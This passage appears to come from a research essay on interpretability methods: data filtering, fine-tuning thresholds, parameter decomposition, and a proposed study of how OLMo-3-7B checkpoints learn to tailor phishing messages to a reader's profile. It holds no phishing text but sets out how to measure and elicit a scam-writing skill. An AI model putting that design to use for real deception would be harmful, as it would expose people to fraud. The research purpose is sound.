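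This test has two problems. A broad filter removes more than its target, so a lost capability may have depended on neighbouring subjects. Each filtered model also comes from a separate training run, so its circuits may differ for reasons unrelated to the filter. We can also learn little about phishing from the biology results, because the biology questions required specialised facts, whereas urgency, flattery and excuses appear in novels, adverts and ordinary letters. A filter for scams would leave those texts in the training data, so it would probably have a weaker effect.

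### How little brings the capability out

The sixth test measures how much training the earlier checkpoint needs before it shows the capability. A changed trigger should need very few examples, a new connection should need more, and a new part that stores many facts should need the most. There was such a difference in the biology experiments, between a few hundred steps and 10,000.

The size of a change to a model's weights also limits how much information it can add. The smallest structured change to a weight matrix, called a rank-one update, makes the matrix respond to one pattern in its input by adding one pattern to its output. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 numbers. At 2 bits per number, they could store about 2 kilobytes, or roughly a page of text. If such a change made a model good at hacking, nearly everything the skill requires must already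 have been in the model.

A 2-kilobyte change is large enough to add a small new part, such as a detector for hesitation, so a small change rules out a large store of new knowledge but doesn't prove recombination. Needing many examples doesn't prove that the model built a new circuit either, because the researchers may have chosen a poor learning rate. As a control, they could measure how many examples the same checkpoint needs to learn an invented skill and how many it needs to start using a skill it already has.

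### Splitting the weights themselves

Most of these tests examine activations, which are the results of a computation. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights, which do the computing, into separate mechanisms. In principle, it could show directly whether training strengthened an old mechanism or built a new one.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed a version that writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

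weight matrix ≈ sum of (pattern that a piece writes × pattern that it reads)

The method looks for pieces that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any given input. Switching off any combination of the other pieces should leave the output for that input unchanged. To enforce this, an adversarial search looks for the combination that changes the output most, and training adjusts the pieces to reduce that change.

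They decomposed a whole but tiny language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Many of the pieces had recognisable functions. One pair, for example, detects "it" followed by a form of "to be". The pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, so a comparison that counted heads could miss a new mechanism spread over existing ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues propose using the pieces to interpret training by describing each weight update as a combination of strengthening, weakening or modifying old pieces and creating new ones. This is close to the distinction between stronger and new parts, though a new piece could be a copy of an old function in another layer. They caution that a short description of the weights is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation. The decomposition is also not fully reliable, since a long enough adversarial search found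 supposedly unimportant pieces that drastically changed the output when switched off together.

By September 2026 a related method had been applied to larger models, but only one matrix at a time. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed single matrices from three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. They tied each piece to a feature that the model reads or writes, because a matrix can be split in many ways and the weights alone don't determine which is right. To check whether the pieces made sense, they gave a language model four examples that activated one piece and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. On Gemma 2 2B it succeeded 62% of the time. When they used the method of Bushnaq and colleagues on the same matrix, it succeeded 20% of the time, which is the rate for guessing. Cao and colleagues left to future work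 the comparison of a base model with its fine-tuned version.

### A design for phishing text

Researchers could combine these tests in one study of OLMo-3-7B, whose checkpoints are public. They would use checkpoints from before the model learned to refuse, so that refusals didn't hide what it could do. The people and organisations in the study would all be invented, and the messages would never leave the laboratory. A phishing detector would confirm that each message was a phishing attempt, and a rating model would score from 0 to 100 how believable the message would be to the person described in a profile.

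Overall believability would partly measure fluent prose, so the study should focus on how well the model adapts a message to its reader:

fit score = average rating with the intended reader's profile − average rating with another reader's profile

Suppose that the score rises from 5 at an earlier checkpoint to 25 at a later one, leaving a gap of 20 points. (If no pair of checkpoints showed a clear rise, there would be nothing to explain.) The study could then proceed as follows:

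1. Use sales letters and book recommendations to find "fit features", which represent how well a message suits its reader. Fix the list before examining any phishing text.
2. Look for these features in the earlier checkpoint, using both probes and a crosscoder. For a model with a billion parameters, Bayazit and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to compare three checkpoints at one layer. A model with 7 billion would take longer.
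3. Patch values into the earlier checkpoint, first from its own sales letters and then from the later checkpoint.
4. Ablate the fit features in the later checkpoint, together with any backups.
5. Fine-tune the earlier checkpoint on increasing numbers of examples from staff training on phishing, and record how many it needs.

The table shows what four explanations predict, using illustrative numbers. A new general part would help with harmless letters as well as scams. A new scam-only part would work separately from the fit features that harmless letters use. If the connection is new, the earlier checkpoint already represents fit when it writes a scam but doesn't use it to choose the pretext. If the trigger changed, the whole circuit works in sales letters but is inactive in scams.

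| Measurement (all figures illustrative) | New general part | New scam-only part | New connection | Changed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy for fit in the earlier checkpoint, sales letters (guessing = 50%) | 52% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Probe accuracy for fit in the earlier checkpoint, phishing text | 52% | 52% | 85% | 52% |
| Gap closed by the earlier checkpoint's own values from sales letters | 5% | 5% | 5% | 75% |
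| Gap closed by the later checkpoint's attention patterns alone | 5% | 5% | 75% | 5% |
| Gap closed by the later checkpoint's fit values and attention patterns together | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Fit score for phishing lost when the harmless fit features are ablated in the later checkpoint | 80% | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Examples needed to close half the gap | 20,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 50 |

No single row separates all four explanations. For instance, ablation gives the same result for a new general part as for both kinds of recombination, but the first row separates them, because only the new general part was missing from the earlier checkpoint. The row with 75% in every column is a control. If that transplant failed, it would mean that the researchers had missed something important or that the patching wasn't working, and they could not interpret the two rows above.

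Two hundred messages should be enough for the study. If the ratings of individual messages have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the two ratings of each message vary independently, each fit score would have a standard error of about 2 points. That is precise enough to distinguish closing 75% of the gap (15 points) from closing 5% (1 point).

Removing scams from the training data would take far more compute, because it means training another model. Researchers could reduce the compute by training a smaller model, or by resuming training from an early checkpoint and filtering scams out of the remaining data, although that checkpoint would already have been trained on some.

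The rating model is the weakest part of the design. It may give higher scores for personal details that would make a real reader suspicious, so the fit score could rise without the emails becoming more effective. A second rating model from another developer would reveal some of these errors, but not those that both models share. The study could therefore explain how OLMo-3-7B learned to write messages that a rating model scores as well suited to their readers, which may not be the same as learning to deceive people.
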